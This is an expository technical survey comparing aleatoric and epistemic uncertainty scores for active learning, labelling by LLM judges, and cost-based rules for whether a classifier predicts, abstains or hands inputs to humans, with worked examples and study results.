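On an easier set of cats, dogs and wild animals, where the best predictor gets 0.23% of images wrong, all three rules ended at about 97–98% accuracy. With selection by reducible loss, accuracy dipped at first, while the rule was choosing hard examples. A more sophisticated rule can improve accuracy only slightly when the task is easy and nearly every input is clear.

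The same question arises in regression, where the model predicts a number. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) studies networks that take a small labelled table as input and predict the missing values without further training. These networks usually output a single distribution for the noisy measurement. If that distribution is normal with variance s², it is consistent with any division of s² between measurement noise and uncertainty about the underlying signal. For example, the output would be the same if a variance of 1 were 0.9 signal uncertainty and 0.1 noise, or the reverse. Even a perfect predictive distribution doesn't determine the split without a further assumption or source of information.

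Bergna and colleagues generated artificial tasks with a known noise-free signal and a known noise level, and tuned pretrained networks to predict the two through separate outputs. For comparison, they tuned the same networks on the same tasks without the separate outputs. Each model started with 1,024 labels from a real dataset and chose another 1,024, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000.

Choosing inputs by signal uncertainty gave a lower root-mean-square error than choosing by total variance in seven of ten comparisons across five datasets and two pretrained networks. But all ten gaps were smaller than one standard deviation across runs, and the largest was about 1%. The benefit was clearer in a related task, choosing which settings of a learning algorithm to try next when each trial gives a noisy result. In that task, the better of the two separated models had an average rank of 2.50 among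 eight methods, compared with 3.62 for its matched counterpart. Bergna and colleagues conclude that separation helps most when noise is large relative to uncertainty about the signal.

### Buying expert labels for a language-model judge

Companies increasingly use large language models as judges to grade outputs in place of human experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) examines which items such a company should still send to the experts. The goal is to estimate how a whole pool of annotators would split over each item. Labels therefore improve the estimate for the item being labelled, whereas in the earlier experiments they improved a model that would be used on other inputs. An ambiguous item can be worth labelling if nobody yet knows how the annotators would split.

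Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of labels already collected. This number is the "trust" in the judge, and a small regression estimates it from features of the item. Real labels then add to the total. If m is the resulting estimate of the label distribution and N is the trust plus the number of real labels, the expected reduction in squared error from one more label is

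(1 − Σ m_j²) / (N + 1)².

Suppose the trust is 5 for every item. Item A has no labels, and the judge predicts an 80/10/10 split over three categories. Item B has ten labels, split evenly between two of the categories, and the judge predicts the same even split. B has the higher entropy, at 0.69 nats against 0.64 for A. But the formula gives 0.0094 for A and 0.0020 for B, so the next label is worth almost five times as much on A.

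The main test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lail took 3,113 items, revealed between zero and ten labels for each, and reserved half of each item's annotations for scoring. Each rule sent its 311 top-ranked items, a tenth of the total, to the experts. The table gives the total error removed, where error is the summed absolute difference between the estimated and actual label shares.

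| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels first | 14.3 |
| One-label value (the formula above) | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Judge's stated confidence, lowest first | 8.1 |

Ranking by mutual information removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than random choice. But labelling the least-labelled items first did about as well as the full method and needs no model. The estimated trust was nearly the same for every item, equivalent to about five labels, so the ranking depended mostly on the label counts. Lail acknowledges this and says a fairer test needs items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge.

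Lail had planned in advance to compare the one-label value with entropy, and that result was inconclusive, with a 95% interval for the advantage of −2.2 to 9.4. The interval for the comparison with mutual information is 1.7 to 11.9, but that comparison was one of several exploratory ones. With twice the budget the advantage grew to 12.8 units, and at smaller budgets the result was inconclusive.

A companion experiment showed that the method can separate a judge's ignorance from genuine disagreement when the familiarity signal is good. The judge predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions that ranged from useless to precise. The epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. Total entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, so the practical difference between the two rankings was small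 even in this experiment.

### When total uncertainty chooses better

The broadest comparison suggests the opposite. In their *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tested many uncertainty methods in active learning on two tabular datasets and CIFAR-10. Every run began with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 more per round, for ten rounds on the tabular datasets and nine on CIFAR-10. For each method, they selected inputs by its own score, at random, and by two simple rules that use only the predicted probabilities. One of these rules, margin sampling, picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

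On the tables, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most failed to beat the same network with random selection. Selecting by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting by epistemic uncertainty, and much better on one dataset. The strongest specialised methods were calibration methods, which only correct a network's probabilities and provide no epistemic score.

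On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did better than single networks, but mainly because an ensemble is a better classifier. Ensembles trained on randomly chosen inputs already matched a single network that used margin sampling. Total uncertainty was again at least as good as epistemic uncertainty for choosing inputs, though the gap was smaller. Comparing the same model under different selection rules is important when reading other studies, because an ensemble may beat a single network even if its selection rule doesn't help.

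Hofman and colleagues suggest that ambiguity scores are high near the boundaries between classes, and that labels there are useful. For example, if 1,000 inputs lie in a row, with 4s to the left of an unknown boundary and 9s to the right, about ten labels can locate the boundary. Each label goes to the input in the middle of the stretch that could contain the boundary, which halves that stretch. Choosing inputs at random would mean labelling most of the 1,000 to locate the boundary as exactly.

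Even when no input is truly ambiguous, a network that hasn't located the boundary between two classes will give inputs near it probabilities close to 50/50. Their "ambiguity" scores are then high because of loss that more labels could reduce. Feature density is a poor guide to which inputs these are, since the boundary can run between two well-populated classes where nothing is novel. Disagreement within an ensemble can identify them if its members place the boundary differently.

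This may explain why the evidence from regression leans the other way. Predicting a number involves no boundary between classes, so high noise in a region doesn't indicate a boundary that more labels would help to locate. The same reasoning would also explain the contrast with the 2021 digits, where almost all the high-entropy images were ambiguous by design and few were clear images near an uncertain boundary. This explanation is plausible but not established, because no experiment has yet varied the share of ambiguous inputs while holding everything else fixed.

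Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that an epistemic score based on zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted label is right, consistently did best in active learning. The score measures how far each ensemble member's highest probability exceeds the probability it gives to the ensemble's preferred label, averaged over all members. It is zero whenever all the members prefer the same label.

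| Two members' probabilities | Mutual information (nats) | Zero-one epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.40) | 0.14 | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Mutual information ranks the first input higher because the members' probabilities are further apart. The zero-one score ranks the second higher because its members disagree about which label to predict, which happens near a boundary whose position is still uncertain given the data. The two studies share authors and seem to conflict. Their results would be consistent if labels are most useful where they could change a predicted label, but neither study tested this. Hofman and colleagues also say in the *probly* paper that epistemic uncertainty may have performed poorly because it was poorly estimated, rather than because the principle is wrong.

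### Batches that repeat themselves

Retraining after every label takes a lot of compute, so most systems request labels in batches. The inputs with the highest scores are often near-copies of one another, and once the first is labelled, labelling the others may add little information. With 1,000 queries per round, this could waste many labels. The problem affects novelty scores as well as entropy.

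BatchBALD, which Andreas Kirsch and colleagues introduced in 2019, scores the mutual information of a whole batch together to avoid redundant queries. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example with noisy labels in which the best batch of two under BatchBALD still queries the same noisy point twice.

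They attribute this to confusing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. The first table of this section suggests a slightly different account. When the label share p is unknown, a first label provides 0.19 nats of information about it and a second still provides 0.14, because one noisy label leaves p very uncertain. A second query at the same point is therefore informative, but what it reveals is the value of p there, which may hardly affect predictions elsewhere.

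Ober and colleagues propose scoring the joint uncertainty of the predicted probabilities instead of the labels. Two queries at the same point have perfectly correlated probabilities, so the second adds nothing and the rule avoids it. In five runs on CIFAR-10 with a small network, their rule gave slightly higher accuracy than BatchBALD when labels were acquired one at a time. With batches of 10 and 50, it again gave higher accuracy and was much faster to compute. The experiment was small, stopping at 500 labels for batches of 10 and 2,500 for batches of 50, but the one-dimensional example shows that mutual information alone doesn't stop a system from choosing noisy inputs.

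### Novel inputs that are not worth learning

A pool gathered from real use will contain torn envelopes, blank scans and pictures of shoes. These inputs are highly novel, so a rule that picks the lowest feature density will select them first. The 2021 digit experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because the filter had already removed junk from the ambiguous images and the clean images came from a curated collection.

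Ambiguous digits resemble one another, so labelling a few makes the rest familiar, which may have kept density from selecting too many of them. This effect is much weaker for damaged scans, because each can be strange in a different way and labelling one may leave the next just as novel. If a pool held 200 such scans and the system requested five labels per round, it could use 40 rounds on them, nearly the whole budget with which density reached 70% in the 2021 experiment.

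Labelling an outlier can also make the novelty score less reliable. Suppose a labeller who must choose a digit labels a blank scan as a 1. If the class of 1s had 20 images with a standard deviation of 1 along some feature, and the scan lies 10 units from their mean, the standard deviation rises to about 2.4. The Gaussian for that class then covers a much wider region, so images that should get high novelty scores get lower ones.

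This problem affects ensembles less predictably. The members may disagree about a junk input, as the 2021 filter relies on them doing, and a system that selects inputs by mutual information would then request a label for it. They may also agree with great confidence, as they did at the far point (10, 0) in the two-class example. Such agreement is a fault in a system meant to detect strange inputs, but in active learning it avoids wasting a label on junk.

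Novelty scores measure distance from the labelled data and ignore how often similar inputs will occur. A better score would multiply the expected reduction in error by the share of future inputs that benefit from it. An engineer can approximate that share by counting the images in the unlabelled pool that are near a candidate in feature space. A digit style with 300 close neighbours in the pool is worth labelling before a blank scan with none. It also helps to give labellers a "none of these" option and exclude images marked that way from the training data for the digit classes.

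### Matching the rule to the pool

Differences in the composition of the pool explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. The table gives the best-supported rule for each situation, though several rows have little evidence behind them.

| Situation | Rule to try first |
|---|---|
| Readers would disagree about a large share of the pool | Mutual information, or feature density if the network has residual connections and spectral normalisation |
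| Most inputs are clear and the classifier already works fairly well | Margin sampling or another measure of total uncertainty |
| The target is a number and the noise varies from input to input | Uncertainty about the underlying signal |
| Items differ mainly in how many labels they already have | Fewest labels first |
| Large batches | A rule that penalises similar inputs within the batch |
| Uncurated data with junk or rare oddities | Any of these rules, after screening out inputs that have few neighbours in the pool |

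A small pilot can estimate how much of a pool is ambiguous, which engineers seldom know in advance. Two people could independently label the same 100 randomly chosen inputs. If most of the inputs were evenly split between two labels, the labellers would disagree on as many as half of them. If nearly all the inputs were clear, disagreements would be rare and mostly due to mistakes. A high disagreement rate is a reason to avoid entropy sampling, and a low rate is a reason to try margin sampling.

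The pilot labels are also useful later for measuring the model's accuracy, which requires a random set. Inputs chosen by any acquisition rule are unrepresentative, so they give a distorted estimate. The engineer can also compare the chosen rule with random selection for a few rounds, using the same model and budget. Many methods lost to random selection in the *probly* benchmark, so this check is worth running before committing the rest of the labelling budget.

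## Choosing an action for ambiguous inputs and another for novel ones

Once a classifier is in service, the system can use the same two scores to decide how to handle each new input. A two-threshold rule compares each score with its own cut-off and assigns a different action to each score. Designers of such systems mostly agree that the actions should differ, but they disagree about which action to assign to each score, and especially about whether a person should see the ambiguous cases.

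### The rule and the order of its tests

The rule has three steps:

1. Compute the novelty score. If it is above its cut-off, hand the input to a human or a stronger model and stop.
2. Otherwise compute the ambiguity score. If it is above its cut-off, abstain or hedge.
3. Otherwise return the most probable label.

The novelty test comes first because, as Mukhoti and colleagues found, class probabilities mean little on unfamiliar inputs.

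The four points from the two-class example show the effect of testing novelty before ambiguity. Suppose the log-density cut-off is −7, as before, and the entropy cut-off is 0.5 nats, which is roughly an 80/20 split between two classes. The rule predicts B for (2, 0), returns "A or B" for (0, 0), and hands off (0, 6) and (10, 0). If the system tested ambiguity first, only the response to (0, 6) would change. The system would return "A or B", although the input may be neither.

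The order of the two tests matters only when both scores are high. For those inputs, testing ambiguity first would also make the outcome depend on chance. The predictive entropy for a shoe varies from network to network, so one network would give a hedged answer and another would pass the shoe to a human.

Even a better-calibrated classifier still needs a novelty test. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that softmax outputs tend to stay overconfident far from the training data, and that standard calibration can't change which inputs rank as most uncertain. At (10, 0), the log odds in favour of B are 40. A temperature of 2 reduces them to 20, which still gives A a probability of only about two in a billion.

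According to Hendrickx and colleagues, testing novelty first saves computation and makes it clear why the system gave no answer, because a novelty detector can filter inputs before they reach any predictor. An ambiguity test usually needs the predictor's output. With feature density, however, the saving is negligible because the system has to run nearly the whole network to get the features.

Some inputs that the rule hands to the expert will be ambiguous as well as novel, such as a smudged numeral in an unfamiliar script. The expert therefore needs to be able to name two labels or answer "cannot tell". Otherwise, the system would record a forced guess as a clear answer and might later train on it.

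### Different actions for the same two scores

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi et al., 2025) describes a video system that switches to a larger model only when epistemic uncertainty is high and aleatoric uncertainty is low. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) takes nearly the reverse approach for a text classifier, sending ambiguous inputs to human review and using inputs with high epistemic uncertainty to guide data collection. *Before the Clinic* (2025), which sets out design principles for medical AI, recommends further evaluation for ambiguous cases and abstention when epistemic uncertainty is high.

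| Source | Only novelty or epistemic uncertainty high | Only ambiguity high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold rule above | Hand off | Abstain or hedge | Hand off |
| Peale and colleagues | Hand off | Abstain or predict | Depends on the costs |
| Kumar and colleagues | Switch to a larger model | Keep the current model | Keep the current model and report a wide interval |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Collect training data | Human review | Abstain or escalate |
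| *Before the Clinic* | Abstain | Further evaluation | Not specified |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) also has the model abstain when the training data are too sparse to support a reliable decision, and it gives medicine as an example of where this matters. A clinic already has a doctor present, so a model that abstains there in effect hands the case over. A system can also collect training data and hand over the current input, since it still has to do something with that input.

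The main disagreement is over whether to send ambiguous inputs to a more capable decision-maker. Mukherjee et al. do, while Peale et al. and Kumar et al. do not.

### Switching to a larger model on video

Kumar and colleagues tested their approach on MOT17, a collection of street videos for tracking pedestrians. For each frame, a controller chose one of five sizes of the YOLOv8 object detector. Over seven videos, the controller used 58.2% less computation than running the largest detector throughout, and the average overlap between predicted and true boxes changed by 0.4%. Always using the medium-sized detector would have saved 62% of the computation, but its quality fell sharply on the most variable scenes.

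They also ran a controller that used a single total-uncertainty score. It saved only 44.6% on average across five videos, because it also chose larger models when the uncertainty came from the image itself. This large difference favours separate scores, provided that both controllers tracked pedestrians equally well.

The controller learned its policy by reinforcement learning, from trial decisions scored by a reward, rather than simply applying two fixed cut-offs. Its inputs included the detection score, the size of each box and the two uncertainties. The learned policy resembled the rule, since it escalated almost only when the epistemic score exceeded about 0.6. But Kumar and colleagues had designed the reward to encourage this behaviour, so the resemblance isn't independent support for the rule.

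Kumar and colleagues' aleatoric score may also not measure ambiguity. The score is an input's distance from the average feature vector in a reference set, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction. Mukhoti and colleagues use a similar distance as a novelty score. A shoe's features would probably lie far from those of the average pedestrian, so Kumar and colleagues' rule could withhold the larger model from the kind of input that the two-threshold rule hands off.

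Kumar and colleagues treat a large distance as a sign of blur or a blocked view. Higher scores were associated with worse detections on MOT17, where the average correlation between the score and box overlap was −0.52. But a poor detection by one model doesn't show that a larger one would also have failed. Running the small and large detectors on the same high-scoring frames and comparing their errors would test this directly.

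### Sending ambiguous reviews to people

Mukherjee and colleagues built a classifier that reads a restaurant review, estimates concepts such as whether the service was good, and predicts the overall sentiment from those estimates. Five small prediction heads share one language model, and the variance among their predictions is the epistemic score. A separate output, trained to predict when human annotators marked a concept as "unknown", gives the ambiguity score. Mukherjee and colleagues split the reviews at the median of each score and measured the classifier's accuracy in the four groups.

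| | Low ambiguity | High ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic uncertainty | 78.8% (automate) | 85.7% (human review) |
| High epistemic uncertainty | 56.6% (collect training data) | 65.3% (abstain or escalate) |

The classifier was most accurate on the reviews that the scheme sends to people. A human who matched the recorded labels less than 85.7% of the time would make the results worse. Mukherjee and colleagues accept this but argue for human review because people may legitimately disagree with the majority label.

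If the aim is to get the present input right, the same figures support handing over the clear reviews on which the heads disagree, because the classifier gets 43% of these wrong and collecting training data won't correct those errors. With median cut-offs, the system can automate only a quarter of its work if the two scores are unrelated.

The ambiguity score had a rank correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators chose "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. Much of this advantage comes from training on those annotations, since the correlation fell to 0.356 when Mukherjee and colleagues removed the ambiguity output.

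An "unknown" mark often means that the review doesn't mention the concept, rather than that people disagree about what the review means. Reviews with high ambiguity scores averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the others, and one was the single word "Disappointing." A human reviewer who sees only that word can't tell whether the food or the service was at fault, though the customer could.

In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced some of the classifier's concept estimates with the true values on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews with 20 concepts. Correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty. They argue that people disagree most about the concepts that matter most to the final label.

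The result suggests that it can be well worth handing an ambiguous input to someone who can supply the missing information. It is weak evidence about human experts, because a language model produced the "true" values and SST-2 has no record of human disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues also report gains of 18.7 and 6.4 points on the restaurant reviews, but these are hard to interpret. That dataset has only four concepts, so correcting the top five should fix all of them under either ranking.

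### Should a person decide the ambiguous cases?

The argument against handing ambiguous inputs to a human is that experts who see the same input will disagree too. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) applies this to label queries, arguing that it makes sense to spend an investigator's time on a case only if some of the uncertainty is reducible.

A single expert can even do worse than the model. Suppose 70% of careful readers call a digit a 4 and 30% call it a 9. A model that always answers 4 agrees with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. An expert drawn from the same population agrees with another random reader only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A majority vote among five experts raises this only to 63%. The oracle in Peale and colleagues' analysis avoids the problem because it returns the whole label distribution, which in practice would take a large panel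 to estimate.

The argument doesn't apply to a person who has information the model lacks, like the postal clerk who can read the name of the town. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Location would explain much of what the model can't predict, so an estate agent who knows the street could predict better.

A person may also be able to obtain information that nobody has yet. A doctor who receives an unclear scan can order another test, the kind of further evaluation that *Before the Clinic* recommends. *A2C* (2024), a framework for human–AI teams, passes ambiguous cases to human experts. If the expert is also unsure, the expert and the AI investigate together. The framework did well in tests, but these took place in a simulated environment.

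*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a crop-disease classifier that sends ambiguous images for manual analysis, but it uses the phrase for uncertain cases in general, not just for ambiguity in the sense used here. A plant pathologist may find many of those images clear.

The remaining argument for a hand-off is about authority. If 60% of readers consider a post insulting and 40% don't, more evidence won't settle whether a website should remove it. Someone has to choose, and the people affected may reasonably want a person who can explain the choice and hear an appeal. Accuracy figures don't measure this benefit. A human doesn't have to decide on each post separately, because the people responsible can set a policy once, such as removing posts that most readers would find insulting, and let the system apply it.

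A small trial can show which argument holds for a particular application. The builders could have two experts independently label the same 100 ambiguous inputs, with whatever other information they would have in real use. Two postal clerks who can see the whole envelope would probably agree on most of the hard-to-read handwriting, which would justify handing those cases over. If the experts still disagree about as often as the original annotators did, handing inputs over improves accuracy very little.

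### Does a person know more about a novel case?

The case for handing novel inputs to a human also assumes that the human is more familiar with them than the model is. This is obviously true of a person looking at a barred 7 or a shoe. It is less certain for a doctor who has never seen a rare disease or an investigator facing a new kind of fraud.

Hendrickx and colleagues list several reasons why an input may differ from the training data, and the right response depends on the reason. If the training set left out a situation that people know well, handing the input to a person works. If a broken sensor produced the input, a person may be unable to read it either, and the remedy is to repair the sensor and measure again. If the world has changed, similar inputs will keep arriving, so the system also needs new labels and retraining. An attacker may also have constructed the input to mislead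 the classifier, so the expert who reviews it needs to know that this is possible.

A stronger model won't necessarily handle unfamiliar inputs better either. If it was trained on the same photographs as the weaker model, both may lack examples of the same rare object. Kumar and colleagues found that the average epistemic score on MOT17 fell from 0.57 with the smallest YOLOv8 detector to 0.24 with the largest. This is consistent with larger models handling unfamiliar inputs better, but the score describes each model's internal features and doesn't measure its errors.

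Systems that learn when to hand off estimate from past cases whether the human or the model is more likely to be right, and those estimates can become unreliable when the inputs change over time. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses epistemic uncertainty to choose between hand-off policies, whereas earlier systems relied on a single policy. In fraud detection, both versions of the method outperformed the best existing systems.

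Their method also accounts for limits on how many cases people can review, which a plain two-threshold rule ignores. If a change in the inputs makes 500 cases an hour look novel and the reviewers can handle 50, the system needs another response for the other 450. Abstaining on those is usually safer than sending them to the ambiguity test, where a confident but meaningless probability could be mistaken for a clear answer.

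### Abstaining, hedging and measuring again

When nobody available can resolve an ambiguous input, the system can still choose how much to tell the user. Abstaining is the simplest response, but it withholds anything the model has worked out. If a handwritten digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, the uncertainty is 3.32 bits. Narrowing it to an even choice between 4 and 9 leaves 1 bit, so a model that does this and then abstains withholds 2.32 bits of information. Abstention makes more sense when a partial answer would be useless or when users would treat any answer as definite.

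A set of labels, such as "4 or 9", keeps most of that information. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experiments by Babbar and colleagues in which people's accuracy could improve when they received a set of labels as advice. It also cites work by Straitouri and colleagues on the harm such sets can do, since a set that omits the right label may mislead an expert who would have found it unaided. Someone still has to make the final choice, because a sorting machine can't send a letter to "4 or 9". A clerk given both options can check them against the name of the town.

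Probabilities give the user more information than a set of possible labels. "Benign or malignant" could describe a tumour with a 10% chance of being malignant or one with a 50% chance, and a doctor might treat the two patients differently. Users can also weigh the probabilities by how bad each kind of error would be for them, which the designer may not know. However, the probabilities have to be well calibrated, and the user has to be comfortable with numbers.

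Further measurement is the only one of these responses that can reduce the ambiguity itself. It might mean a second photograph, another medical test or a question to the user. It takes time and may require more resources than the decision justifies, so it works best when the system can identify the missing information. A sharper image helps if the first was blurred, but not if the writer formed a numeral halfway between a 4 and a 9.

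Peale and colleagues point out that predicting can be the best action even when the irreducible loss is high, depending on the drawbacks of abstaining and of handing over to a human. If a song could be either folk or country, a music service probably does less harm by picking the likelier label than by leaving the song out.

### How people respond when advice names the source of doubt

If the system hedges, the user has to know what to do with the uncertainty. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, ran two online experiments on whether people treat the two kinds differently. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw an AI estimate with a range around it, and could then revise their answer. The main measure was the weight of advice:

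weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate).

If someone first says $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and changes their answer to $350,000, their weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting the midpoint of the AI's range.

In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 12 houses. Half were told the AI's uncertainty was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). The stated uncertainty ranged from 3% to 90%. People relied less on the advice as uncertainty rose (coefficient −0.338, p < 0.001), but the label itself made almost no difference (−0.003, p = 0.95). Reliance seemed to fall faster under the epistemic label, but the difference was not statistically significant (−0.170, p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues present the steeper fall as a finding in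 their conclusion, which overstates the result.

The design gave participants little reason to distinguish the labels. Holstein and colleagues simulated the advice and shifted each estimate away from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, whichever label the participant saw. The advice was therefore equally wrong in both groups. Participants also had to give a price and could not consult a local agent or request more details about the house. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the doubt may not matter in this situation.

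In the second experiment, another 80 people judged 16 apartments each. One group saw only the AI's price range, while the other also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the groups (0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the levels added, p = 0.315).

In the group that saw separate levels, people relied less on the AI as either kind of uncertainty rose. The table shows the estimated change in the weight of advice relative to a "very low" level, for people whose first estimate was outside the AI's range.

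| Stated level | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.134 | −0.033 |
| High | −0.217 | −0.179 |
| Very high | −0.267 | −0.244 |

The two columns did not differ significantly at any level. When both kinds were very low, the average weight was 0.88. When both were very high, the average was 0.18 and the median was 0, so people ignored the advice in at least half of those responses.

In an exploratory analysis, people did seem more likely to reject advice outright when they saw that one kind of uncertainty was high or very high than when they saw only the combined range (adjusted p = 0.026 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.053 for epistemic). Holstein and colleagues didn't measure whether people rejected the advice they should have or whether their final estimates became more accurate, so more rejection isn't necessarily an improvement.

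Everyone in the analysis had also passed a comprehension check after a tutorial on the two kinds of uncertainty, so ordinary users would probably distinguish them even less. A system that needs people to respond differently to each kind should therefore tell them what to do as well as why it is uncertain. For an ambiguous house price, it could ask for the condition of the building, and for an unfamiliar type of house, it could suggest a local agent. Neither experiment tested such messages.

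## Setting the thresholds from the costs of each action

The choice between handing over an input, abstaining and predicting depends on the cost of each action. Peale and colleagues' router estimates the expected cost of all three and chooses the action with the lowest. Its cut-offs therefore follow from two costs that an engineer can often look up or negotiate.

### From three costs to three regions

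Let *IL* be the irreducible loss on an input, *RL* the reducible loss, *a* the cost of a hand-off and *b* the cost of abstaining. All four must be in the same units. Suppose a misread digit costs a post office $1 on average, having a clerk check the envelope costs 5 cents, and returning the letter to its sender costs 30 cents. If the losses are error rates, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.30.

Peale and colleagues assign these expected costs:

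- Predict: IL + RL
- Hand off: IL + a
- Abstain: b

A hand-off removes the reducible loss but not the irreducible loss, because they assume that the human or stronger model knows the true label distribution and nothing more. Comparing the actions two at a time gives three conditions:

- Handing off is cheaper than predicting when IL + a < IL + RL. The irreducible loss cancels, leaving RL > a.
- Handing off is cheaper than abstaining when IL + a < b, or IL < b − a.
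- Predicting is cheaper than abstaining when IL + RL < b.

The system should therefore hand off when RL exceeds a and IL is below b − a. It should abstain when IL plus the smaller of RL and a exceeds b. In all other cases, it should predict.

On a graph with RL on the horizontal axis and IL on the vertical axis, a vertical line at RL = a and a horizontal line at IL = b − a bound the hand-off region. The boundary between predicting and abstaining slopes along IL + RL = b, so the ambiguity cut-off falls from 0.30 when RL is zero to 0.25 when RL is 0.05. A designer can replace this slope with a flat cut-off at 0.25 and lose at most 0.05 on any input, which is tolerable.

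The difference from the two-threshold rule is larger for inputs where both losses are high. That rule hands all novel inputs to a human because their entropy is unreliable. If the system knew that the true irreducible loss was high, abstaining could be better than handing the input over.

If a hand-off costs at least as much as abstaining, the system never needs to hand over, and the decision reduces to Chow's rule with a cut-off of b on the total expected loss. If the system cannot abstain, only the reducible loss affects the decision.

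### Four digits at the post office

The table applies the post office's prices to four kinds of digit. The losses are illustrative averages for digits of each kind.

| Input | IL | RL | Predict | Hand off | Abstain | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Predict |
| Barred 7 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Hand off |
| Scrawled 4 or 9 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Abstain |
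| Smudged numeral in an unfamiliar script | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Abstain |

The "Predict" column adds the two losses, so it is also the total uncertainty. A system that ranks inputs by total uncertainty hands off the scrawl (0.42) before the barred 7 (0.35). But handing off the scrawl raises its loss from 0.42 to 0.45, while handing off the barred 7 would reduce its loss by 0.25. No cut-off on the total can hand off the barred 7 without also handing off the scrawl, because the scrawl's total is higher.

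Having all three actions also lowers the total cost. For one digit of each kind, the lowest possible total is 0.77 with all three actions, 0.97 without hand-offs and 1.04 without abstention.

The same arithmetic can account for a limit on the clerks' time. If too many digits qualify for a hand-off, the designer can raise a above its actual value until the clerks have time for those that still qualify. Barred 7s go to the clerk until a exceeds 0.25, above which returning the letter costs less.

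### When the human knows more than the labels show

The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption about the human. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) has a more general form, in which the cost of a hand-off can be a multiple of the expert's own error plus a fixed fee. In the post office's units, this is e + a, where e is the clerk's expected loss. Peale and colleagues' model is the special case in which e equals IL.

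Suppose the clerk can see the name of the town and so misreads only 10% of the smudged numerals. Handing one off now costs 0.15 and abstaining costs 0.30, so handing off becomes the best action. The same is true for any clerk who misreads fewer than 25% of these numerals. The scrawl should also go to this clerk if the town's name helps as much in reading it.

If the clerk's error rate is 0.10 on every kind of digit, a hand-off saves IL + RL − 0.15 compared with predicting. This saving rises with total uncertainty, so a single score ranks the inputs correctly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes the standard version of this approach, which compares the expert's chance of being right with the classifier's, regardless of why the classifier is unsure. Separating the two losses matters most when the human has trouble with the same inputs as other readers.

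Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts have information that a model lacks, and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients who were identical on all nine facts that a standard risk score uses, then swapped the doctors' admission decisions within each pair. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those nine facts, a swap would have been as likely to improve the decisions as to worsen them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better.

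Those doctors made the right decision for only 55% of patients, compared with 79% for the most accurate cut-off on the risk score. They were cautious and admitted 99% of the patients who needed admission, while the cut-off identified 73%. An expert can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm on average and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), physicians' judgments improved an algorithm's reading of chest X-rays for nearly 30% of patients, a group the method could identify in advance. The value of e should be estimated from the inputs that the system would hand off.

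Sometimes neither the model nor the expert should decide alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task with four labels, in which the model sees one yes-or-no feature and the expert sees another. Each feature narrows the choice to two labels, so either party alone is right half the time, and handing over to the expert doesn't improve accuracy. With both features, the model can identify the label every time. In the post office, the clerk would type in the name of the town and the classifier would use it to make the decision.

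Peale and colleagues also extend their cost model to hand-offs to a single expert when experts disagree, as the readers of the 4 or 9 do. If 95% of readers call a barred 7 a 7 and the rest call it a 2, one clerk's expected loss is 0.095. Adding the clerk's fee of 0.05 brings the cost of the hand-off to 0.145, still the lowest of any action. A majority vote of three clerks triples the fee and raises the total to 0.21.

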